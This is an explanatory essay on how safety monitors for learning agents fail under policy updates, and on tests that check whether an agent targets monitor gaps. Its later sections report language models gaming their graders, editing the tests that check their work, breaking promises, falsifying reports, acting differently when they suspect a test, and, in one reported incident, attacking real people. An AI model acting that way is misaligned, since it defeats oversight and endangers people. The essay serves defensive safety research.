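Data are exchangeable when every ordering is equally likely. The 20 stops are exchangeable if the same driver makes them all under the same conditions, but not if training changes the driver after the 19th. Once training has shifted the driver to the wet lane, it makes 90 per cent of its emergency stops there, so a margin of 3.7 metres is enough for only 10 per cent of them. Recalculating the margin from the old recordings would give the same result, so it would not reveal the problem.

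*C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language model training, includes a theorem that coverage falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new data, apart from a small term for the sample size. The reference driver makes 5 per cent of its stops on wet road and the trained driver 90 per cent, so the distance is 0.85. The margin covers 95 per cent of the reference driver's stops, so the theorem allows coverage to fall to about 10 per cent, and it does fall that far. For coverage to fall by no more than one percentage point, the share of wet stops could rise only from 5 to 6 per cent.

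If engineers know how the policy has changed, they can reweight the old recordings, counting each in proportion to how much more likely it has become. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) reviews this approach. A stop in the wet lane is 0.90/0.05, or 18, times as likely for the trained driver as for the reference driver. Engineers can calculate this from how often each driver uses each lane, without knowing about the water. With only one recorded stop in the wet lane, the method returns an infinite margin there, which is reasonable on so little evidence. A finite margin would take nine such stops, or about 180 recordings in all. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), however, engineers often can't calculate these ratios in practice, particularly when the data have many dimensions.

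Making new recordings after each update may not be enough to set the error margin correctly, because the margin affects the plan, the plan affects how people react, and their reactions affect the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car driving to a goal past a pedestrian who veers away from it, while the car's model wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk straight on. In each round, they ran the current plan 1,000 times, measured the prediction errors and planned again, aiming for a margin that covered 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths. When they calibrated only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating in every round also gave nearly zero coverage at first, because each margin came from the previous plan, and coverage recovered only when the margin had stabilized. Low coverage did not necessarily mean collisions, because a pedestrian who veers away from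 the car is usually safer than the model predicts.

Their remedy is to add an allowance for the change of plan before carrying it out. If q is the margin measured under the old plan, the new margin is

q + β × (largest change in the car's commands),

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the commands. The new plan depends on the new margin, so the two have to be found together. If κ limits how strongly a change in the margin feeds back into the prediction errors, and q is below the old margin r, the new margin is

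(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a test with simulated drones, κ was 0.6 and the first margin was a very cautious 8 metres. The measured errors required only 1.31 metres, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/(1 + 0.6), or 3.82 metres. The margin fell to 1.02 metres by the fifth update, and coverage stayed above 90 per cent throughout. This test was less demanding than the one with the pedestrian, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and every method kept the drones safe.

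The guarantee depends on β, and nobody knows β for real pedestrians. Engineers can estimate it from data, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate. The method also assumes that small changes in behaviour have small effects. A slight turn of the steering wheel can take a car from dry asphalt onto water and halve its friction, which no useful value of β would cover. The guarantee also weakens with each update. Each round had a 5 per cent chance of an unlucky calibration, and after 20 rounds those chances add up to 100 per cent, so the proof no longer guarantees that every round was sound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the approach to controllers that use control barrier functions, and too requires a limit on how much a policy change can alter the errors.

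### Shields that update their model

A shield can also adjust its model while the system is running. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built one that infers the effects of hidden parameters such as friction and mass from a robot's recent movements. It predicts the next state as

b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a),

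where s is the present state and a is the action. The functions g are neural networks that stay fixed after an initial training phase. The coefficients b come from a least-squares fit to recent transitions, so on a slippery floor they change within the episode and the predictions change with them. The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the clearance from obstacles after each, subtracts an error margin and rejects any action with nothing left. The margin grows when recent predictions have been poor, with a target of 2 per cent misses.

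Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, varying gravity, friction, mass and two other parameters from one episode to the next. They combined the shield with a training objective that discourages risky actions. The combination kept violations low while earning competitive rewards, even with parameter values outside the training range, and compared well with methods that received the true parameter values.

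Their theorem assumes that the margin covers the prediction error with the stated probability, and a change of policy puts that assumption in doubt. Adaptive conformal prediction aims for the right miss rate on average over time, so 20 misses in 1,000 steps meet a 2 per cent target even if all of them happen in the wet lane. Kwon and colleagues also trained the functions g on 1,000 episodes from a different policy and then froze them, so a new policy can reach states that were rare in the training data. They warn of "false confidence" when the data cover extreme conditions poorly.

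Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relearn the model from the agent's experience. The engineer supplies a list of possible transitions but no probabilities. The program counts how often each transition occurs as the agent trains, turns the counts into a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 per cent. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

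Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In four of the five environments, an average of between 0 and 4.5 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. In the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, the figure was 8.3 per cent. The aircraft policy also earned slightly more reward than one trained behind a shield with the true probabilities. They explain that the agent visits high-reward states more often, which narrows their probability ranges and makes them seem safer than states it has hardly explored.

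Reward can therefore influence this monitor through the data it learns from. This differs from exploiting a gap, because every range may contain the true probability and the shield may just have too little data about the alternatives. But the shield's ranking of actions still partly reflects which actions earned the agent more reward. More frequent updates made this worse for the aircraft, where 12.9 per cent of episodes were unsafe when the shield changed every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent when it changed every 2,000. In a task about steering near a gravity well, frequent updates removed the unsafe episodes, but the final policy's average reward was negative.

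Relearning also lags behind the policy. Suppose the monitor in the wet-lane example recorded how often braking fails but not in which lane. As training moved the driver into the wet lane, the recorded failure rate would climb from 2 towards 36 per cent, and the shield would eventually become stricter. By then the collisions would already have happened, and the shield would be stricter in the dry lane too. If the monitor also recorded the lane, the shield could at least become stricter only in the wet lane.

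### Caution where data are scarce

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the data. In the simplest case, with a single exact observation, the standard deviation at a distance d is

σ √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)),

where σ is its value far from any data and ℓ is a length scale that the model learns. At a tenth of the length scale the standard deviation is 10 per cent of σ, and at one length scale it is already 80 per cent.

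*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process model of the dynamics to build a shield that works like an implicit Simplex monitor. The shield simulates the backup controller and computes a region around each simulated state that should contain the real state with high probability. The policy may act only if all these regions avoid danger and the last one lies where the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. When a changed policy moves into unfamiliar states, the regions widen and the shield intervenes more often, before anything has gone wrong.

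Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and measured no violations at the end of training. Some occurred earlier, before there was enough data to estimate the model's uncertainty. On a hopping robot, the shield allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, which adds up to at most 10 per cent over 1,000 steps. It kept the robot safe by overriding the learned policy at every step, so the robot earned the reward for staying upright.

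The widening depends only on the model's inputs. If those leave out the road surface, plenty of dry recordings will make the model just as confident about the wet lane. The proof also requires a backup controller already known to work on the real system, and it assumes that predictions follow bell curves. Goodall and Belardinelli found this assumption broadly accurate, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks, simulated predictions from the twelfth step onwards failed a test for the symmetry of a bell curve. This failure matters for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, which depends on the curve's tails.

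### Checking the model during operation

A monitor can compare each observed transition with what its model allows. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, generate this check automatically from a safety proof. If the last transition fits the model's equations, the agent must choose among the actions the proof covers. If it doesn't fit, the agent may choose any action. A Simplex system would hand control to a backup at this point, but Fulton and Platzer reason that an inaccurate model can no longer justify restricting the agent. One version of their method rewards the agent for returning to conditions the model describes.

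The method was tested on a simulated car following another. When the model was accurate, the car never crashed from any of nearly 13,000 starting states, while a car trained without the check crashed from more than 10,000 of them. A second test added a 5 per cent chance at each step that the cars' relative position would suddenly shift, which the model did not include. The car crashed from only three to seven starting states, partly because it fell so far behind that it lost the leading car from more than 95 per cent of starting states. When the chance of a shift was 50 per cent, it crashed from 41 states, or 34 with the reward for returning to modelled conditions.

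The check examines a step that has already happened, so it helps only if the mismatch appears while the system can still recover. In the wet lane, it appears too late for any backup controller to stop the car. The car could expose the mismatch earlier by braking hard for a moment well before the crossing. The commanded deceleration would have to exceed 3.9 m/s², because under gentler braking the car slows equally on wet and dry roads.

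*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) avoids the timing problem by using the evidence to relax restrictions. The monitor starts with several candidate models and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Each observation removes the candidates it contradicts. With one candidate for μ = 0.8 and another for a wet road with μ = 0.4, the car must at first be ready to brake 51 metres from the crossing. A test stop at 7.8 m/s² rules out the wet-road model, after which 25.5 metres is enough. Without such evidence, the 51-metre requirement remains. The agent can also prioritize safe actions that distinguish between the candidates.

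In another car-following test, an unknown factor altered the car's acceleration in each episode. The method had no crashes and earned more reward than the 2018 version, which crashed 204 times in 1,000 training episodes.

The safety theorem requires one of the candidate models to be accurate throughout. A car that tests its brakes in the dry lane and then moves into the wet one breaks this condition, because it has already discarded the model it now needs. A policy trained for speed would have a reason to test in the dry lane, where the result lets it brake later. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates whenever a new subtask begins. A designer could do the same at every lane change, but would first have to realize that lanes can differ. If observations contradict every candidate, the algorithm as published has no model left for ruling out actions, so it permits all of them,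 much like the "paradise state" of Alshiekh and colleagues.

### Limiting departure from a reference policy

Limiting how far the policy may depart from a reference policy whose average harm is known bounds the harm without requiring any knowledge of the model's error, which the approaches so far try to find or measure. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and let h(s, a) be the harm that results. The policy's average harm is the sum of d(s, a) × h(s, a) over all states and actions. If harm is never negative and no d(s, a) is more than c times its value under the reference policy, the policy's average harm is at most c times the reference policy's. With a c of 10, an average harm of 0.1 per cent under the reference policy can rise to at most 1 per cent.

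In the wet-lane example, the reference driver has 5 collisions per 100,000 trips. The trained driver has 90, because it gets into dangerous situations in the wet lane 18 times as often. A limit of 10 would allow at most 50 collisions, and a limit of 2 would allow at most 10. The engineer could set these limits without knowing about the water.

The simplest design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to how often the reference policy would choose them. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference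 policy. In the earlier example, the planner had 981 approved plans, and the only unsafe one was also the most rewarding. Taking the best of 1,000 draws selected the unsafe plan 63.9 per cent of the time, whereas a quantilizer with a q of 10 per cent would select it about 1 per cent of the time. A quantilizer gives up some capability, and *explained simply quantilizers* describes the choice of q as a way to trade effectiveness against risk. It also calls quantilizers purely theoretical for now.

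The limit has to apply to whole sequences of actions. If each action may become 5 per cent more likely, a particular sequence of 200 actions can become 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely. Keeping the total within a factor of 10 allows only about 1.2 per cent per action. The environment responds in the same way to the same actions under both policies, so its probabilities cancel when the engineer compares the two. A limit on whole sequences therefore also covers hidden conditions, such as water on the road, that neither the monitor nor the engineer has recorded.

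Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study a related limit for imperfect reward functions in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. They also prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

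The penalty applies to the states and actions that a policy visits, which together form its occupancy measure. Developers of language models more often penalize differences in actions, but a small difference in one action can lead to very different states later. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing differences in occupancy gave a better true reward in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in language-model training. In some of these environments, they struggled to tune the action penalty so that it prevented hacking but still allowed any real improvement.

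Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which averages over situations and so limits rare harms much less tightly than a cap on every situation. A policy that visits no situation more than 10 times as often as the reference policy has a divergence of at most 9. But a divergence of 9 alone would allow a harm's rate to rise from 0.1 per cent to 9.6 per cent. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 per cent, as the tenfold cap does, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.08. They also estimate the divergence with a neural network, which could be wrong about rarely visited states.

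All these limits need a reference policy that is both safe and useful. If the reference policy causes harm 5 per cent of the time, a cap of 10 means the new policy could still cause harm half the time. The new policy also cannot complete a task that the reference policy never completes. Harm must never be negative, because otherwise large benefits could cancel out large harms and leave a low average. Where a decent reference policy exists, such as a competent human driver, this approach is the most dependable of the four against unknown gaps.

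### What to measure again after each update

The new policy's distance from the reference is the easiest thing to measure. Engineers can estimate it from the two policies' action probabilities before the new policy controls a real system. They should always compare with the original reference, because three successive updates that each stay within a factor of 10 of the previous policy can together reach a factor of 1,000.

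They then need new episodes under the updated policy, with the old margin plus an allowance for the change, to measure

- the share of prediction errors that the margin covers, separately for each lane, speed range or other condition that the policy now favours
- the share of dangerous situations that the monitor averts
- the rate of harm with the monitor running, including harms outside its safety rule
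- how long before the last chance of recovery a mismatch with the model becomes visible.

Of these, the harm rate takes the most episodes to bound. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that harm occurs in at most 1 per cent of a policy's episodes takes 299 episodes without harm. Being that confident about 50 successive policies at once takes 688 episodes for each, or 34,400 in total. Using a fixed reference policy can reduce this number considerably. About 3,000 harmless episodes are enough to show that the reference policy's harm rate is at most 0.1 per cent, and every later policy that stays within a factor of 10 of the reference policy then has a rate of at most 1 per cent. This holds only while the environment stays as it was during the reference test, so a new season, city or set of tyres requires a new test even if the policy hasn't changed.

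## Checking whether an agent targets the gap

After an update, engineers may find that a policy causes more harm undetected by its monitor than the reference policy did. The right remedy depends on the cause. If training drew the policy into a gap because some reward happens to lie there, removing that reward should bring the policy out. If the policy can detect where the monitor is wrong and exploits those errors, closing one gap may only move it to another.

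Engineers therefore need to ask separately whether training selects for behaviour inside the gap and whether the finished policy responds to where the gap is. The answers can differ because a policy can exploit a gap without representing the monitor. The driver that learned to take the emptier lane would take it even without a monitor.

### Comparing false acceptances

The easiest test, and the weakest, is to run the trained policy and the reference policy behind the same monitor and count the false acceptances for each. A check independent of the monitor, such as a friction measurement taken afterwards, has to establish which approved actions were unsafe.

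Suppose that engineers check 10,000 approved actions from each policy and find 40 unsafe ones from the trained policy and 10 from the reference policy. The rates are 0.4 and 0.1 per cent, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.004 × 0.996 / 10,000 + 0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00071.

The difference of 0.003 is about 4.2 standard errors. If the two policies had the same underlying rate, a difference this large would occur less than once in 30,000 comparisons.

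That calculation treats every action as independent, which is rarely true. If each bad approach to the crossing contains four approved actions, the 40 unsafe actions come from only 10 separate events, and the 10 unsafe actions from two or three. The difference is then only about 2.1 standard errors. Counting trips instead of actions avoids this problem and also accounts for drivers that take different numbers of actions per trip. Suppose the reference driver takes 100 actions per trip and the trained driver, which is faster, takes 25. Then 10,000 actions make up 100 trips for the reference driver and 400 for the trained one. Both drivers average one false acceptance in every ten trips, even though the trained driver's rate per action is four times as high.

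Even a large, real difference can't show whether the cause is exploitation or coverage loss. Training may have moved the driver into the wet lane because it earns more reward there. Or training may have changed a habit unrelated to the monitor's errors, which then put the driver into more situations that the monitor misses. Something like this happened to the simulated car of Terrosi and colleagues, which had never trained with its monitor. Reliance can also raise the count of false acceptances. Splitting the count by lane would show where the extra ones occur, but the engineers still wouldn't know whether the driver's pursuit of reward caused them.

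### Retraining with the gap in another place

Engineers can test what training selects for by moving the gap and training again. In the earlier example of two wet lanes with less traffic on the left, they could use three monitors. The first has the wrong friction value for the left lane, the second has the wrong value for the right lane, and the third has the correct value for both. The engineers train new drivers with each monitor, starting from the same point and keeping everything else the same.

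If the drivers take the left lane with all three monitors, training is responding to the traffic. The gap on the left does harm because the reward is in that lane, and moving the gap to the right lane makes it nearly harmless. If the drivers instead go left with the first monitor and right with the second, the monitor's error itself provides reward, most likely because braking late loses less time.

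Each training run counts as one observation, even if the resulting driver makes 10,000 trips, because the driver's lane preference may be an accident of its random seed. Suppose there are ten drivers for each monitor, and nine prefer the left lane with the first monitor but only one does with the second. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 900 experiments.

Each monitor's gap has to stay in one place throughout a run. If it moved, a driver could earn reward by learning to find it, and the test would then create the behaviour that engineers wanted to detect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level ignored the coin when researchers later moved it, and kept running to the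 end. Agents trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was.

The CoinRun result also shows that retraining leaves open whether an agent targets the gap. Training rewarded the first agent for reaching the coin, but the trained agent didn't respond to the coin's position. Similarly, a driver can end up in the gap because late braking earned reward there, but have learned only to keep left.

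### Moving the gap under a finished policy

The strongest test is to freeze the policy and then move the gap. The table shows what three kinds of driver would do, assuming that the last two gain more from late braking than from light traffic.

| Situation | Driver that learned to take the emptier lane | Driver that learned "keep left" because braking came late there | Driver that targets the gap |
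|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and light traffic both on the left | Left | Left | Left |
| Gap moves right, engineers train a new driver | Left | Right | Right |
| Gap moves right, same driver, no more training | Left | Left | Right |

Only the last row distinguishes a fixed habit from targeting, which is why retraining can't replace this test.

Engineers can also change only the driver's information. Suppose its inputs include the distances at which the monitor recently began to brake in each of two lanes. The engineers swap the two lanes' records without changing the monitor. If the driver changes lanes, it is following the record, because nothing else is different. The engineers should also change something irrelevant, such as the monitor's version number, to check whether the driver reacts to anything unfamiliar. If the driver stays in its lane after the swap, the result is harder to interpret,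 because the driver may not target the gap or may never have learned to use that input.

Late braking is different from the gap, since braking at 25.5 metres is correct on a dry road. Engineers can test which of the two a driver follows by moving the water instead of the friction values. If the monitor uses a friction value of 0.8 for both lanes and only the left lane is wet, the gap is in the left lane, and moving the water to the right lane moves the gap there. The monitor still brakes at the same distance in both lanes, so a driver that merely prefers late braking has no reason to change lanes. A driver that follows the gap both when the friction values move and when the water moves is probably tracking the mismatch between the monitor's model and the road. Such a driver would be much more capable and more worrying, because it could find other kinds of gaps.

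### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

A test of a language model can change what the model learns about how people score its work, since there is no record of braking distances to swap. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and measured how far the model's behaviour shifted to match. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They count a monitor that checks a model in use as a grader.

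The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers generated thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it absorbed the preferences as facts.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
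4. They gave both copies the same tasks, without stating either preference, and compared the results.

For a behaviour f, the measured shift is

The measure is the share of f when the grader prefers it and the other authority doesn't, minus the share of f when the other authority prefers it and the grader doesn't.

A positive shift means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues needed the opposing authority because their early results, with only one authority, were ambiguous. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

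One experiment tested honesty in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
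|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by about 68, and the early checkpoint's by about 2. The pattern was similar in a task about falsifying reports. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences on neutral style choices more than the early ones did, while comparisons between other authorities changed little.

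Training that rewards exploiting one check can, at least sometimes, make a model more responsive to information about checks in general. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. On simple Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests.

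The method has had one partial failure on known cases. The researchers built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement identified the first and third correctly on all four sets of coding tasks, but on three of them the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader to begin with. That is plausible, since the measured shift was towards users, but it means that a small shift is weak evidence either way.

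This experiment differs from a test for targeting in two ways. First, it changed what the grader rewards, whereas a gap is a place where the monitor is wrong. Second, the policy was not strictly frozen, because training on the documents alters the model and could change more than the intended belief. This second problem matters less for the comparison between early and late checkpoints, since both went through the same procedure, but that comparison comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

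The design would adapt fairly easily. One copy of an agent could learn that its monitor checks file changes well and network requests badly, and another could learn the reverse. Both would also need to learn that the developers object equally to misuse of either. Otherwise an agent might infer that whatever the monitor neglects is allowed, and its behaviour could change because of an honest misunderstanding.

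### When "targeting" amounts to intention

In ordinary speech, "targeting" suggests intention, and researchers have tried to define when a machine's behaviour justifies attributing intention to it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that people intend to affect an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. To test this, one fixes the outcome at the value the chosen action would give it and checks whether some alternative action is then at least as good. If so, the outcome was part of the reason for the choice. The definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test, which excludes side effects. The intended result is the best of those the agent thought possible.

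Ward and colleagues found a fault in that last step. In their example, a recommendation algorithm earns most when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't influence this, yet the 2018 definition implies that it intends the user to fall asleep. Their own definition applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Leaving out some detail, an agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative π′ such that

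expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcome guaranteed,

and no smaller set of outcomes would do.

Suppose a driver changes lanes whenever the monitor's friction values change. Both lanes have the same traffic, and a trip is worth 10 to the driver in the lane where the monitor brakes late and 9 in the other. If engineers guaranteed late braking in the other lane, a trip there would also be worth 10. This meets the condition, so the driver intends the late braking. If they instead guaranteed that collisions would be as frequent in the other lane as in the late-braking lane, a trip there would still be worth only 9, so the driver doesn't intend the collisions. A penalty for collisions wouldn't change this, because it would lower both values equally.

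The driver that learned to take the emptier lane would still take it if late braking were guaranteed in the busy lane, because that lane would be just as busy. The driver therefore intends to arrive early and does not intend the late braking or the collisions.

The formal accounts support saying that the lane-changing driver targets the monitor's late braking, but not that it targets pedestrians. The collisions are a side effect, even if the driver could predict them. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of an intended result. Readers who think it is bad enough for an agent to foresee and accept a death will need a broader word than "intends".

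The answer also depends on which events the engineer models as separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that someone diverts so that it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the person who diverts the trolley intends only the hit, but if one variable covers both, that person also intends the death. Likewise, an engineer who recorded late braking and collisions together as "in the gap" would conclude that the driver intended both.

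Applying these definitions requires knowing the agent's own utility, which may differ from its training reward, as it does for the CoinRun agent. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the policy changes. In the driver example, the tester makes the monitor brake late in both lanes and checks whether the driver's preference for one lane disappears. The two versions agree if the agent would always choose the best policy after such a change and would switch policies only for a strict gain. These conditions are demanding for any trained system.

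Ward and colleagues also describe how GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, it refused because the added sentence named the explosive and so drew attention to what the text was about. Telling an agent that its monitor has a weakness could have a similar effect, by revealing that somebody considers the matter sensitive.

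### Scoring how close a policy comes to the harm

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure evidence of intention with probabilities instead. Let P be the probability that a policy leads to some event from a given state, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. The intention quotient is

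(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min),

and the denominator is the scope of agency, which measures how much influence the agent had. A high quotient counts as evidence of intention only if the scope is large enough.

Their case study resembles the wet lane. A car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. For the original accident, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. The researchers then varied the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50. This was enough to meet their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 for evidence that the car's policy was hitting the pedestrian intentionally. Two other driving policies ended with quotients of 0.53, which was inconclusive, and 0.14, which was evidence against intention.

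For the driver that learned to take the emptier lane, this method gives a different answer from the causal definitions. The event to measure is entering the gap, starting from the moment before the driver picks a lane, with someone on the crossing. If one possible policy always enters the gap, another never does, and this driver does so 90 per cent of the time, the scope is 1 and the quotient is 0.9. That is well above the threshold, although the driver is only avoiding traffic. The quotient measures how closely a policy's behaviour matches that of a gap-seeking policy, and here avoiding traffic usually leads the driver into the gap too.

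Moving the gap corrects the mistake. With the gap in the other lane, the same driver would enter it only 10 per cent of the time, and its average quotient over the two scenarios would fall to 0.5. A driver that followed the gap would still average 0.9. The choice of scenarios therefore matters more than the formula. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also say that their method needs a correct model of everything relevant to the event, so an analyst whose model also omitted the water would calculate the wrong probabilities.

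### Rare behaviour and unknown gaps

A clean test record may only mean that the behaviour is rare. Suppose a driver follows the gap in none of 3,000 trips. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. For a fleet making a million trips a day, that could be up to 1,000 trips a day.

Testers also can't move a gap they don't know about. An engineer who had never thought about water would have no reason to swap the friction values for wet lanes. Testers can partly address this by planting a gap in a simulator or on a closed track and seeing whether the policy finds it. If it does, the result probably applies to other gaps too. If it doesn't, the evidence is weaker, because the policy may have had no way to sense the planted gap but may have learned in training to sense a different one.

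### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike a car's steering policy, a language model can consider whether it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can cause errors in either direction. A model may behave well because it has detected a test, or badly because it has concluded that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suspicion of being tested is now common among models. All six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished internally between tests and real use. According to cheema, Anthropic's internal readings of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. Disguising tests better may not solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many tests involve high-stakes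 tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a well-informed model has good reason to be suspicious.

It is less clear how much models' behavior changes when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

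Comparing two conditions should largely cancel out the effect of an agent's suspicion that it is being tested, provided the suspicion is equally strong in both. It may not be if only one condition is monitored. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), every trained checkpoint was more likely to identify a test when a cue indicated that someone was watching it. Comparing a monitored agent with an unmonitored one therefore changes both the monitoring and the agent's suspicion. It is safer to leave the monitor on in both conditions and vary only the gap.

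Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because some models recognized the test when the grader's preference was stated openly. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers warn that future models may also notice an implanted belief and hide their real preferences.

Reading a model's written reasoning is an unreliable substitute. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but reasoned openly about the grader in only 30 to 32 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's December report on its pre-release testing, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical paper behind the report,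 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested makes good results more doubtful than bad ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied simulated replicas of the AISI incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers should therefore worry if an agent follows a moved gap, whether or not it suspected a test. If it ignores the gap, they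 should be reassured only to the extent that they can rule out suspicion.
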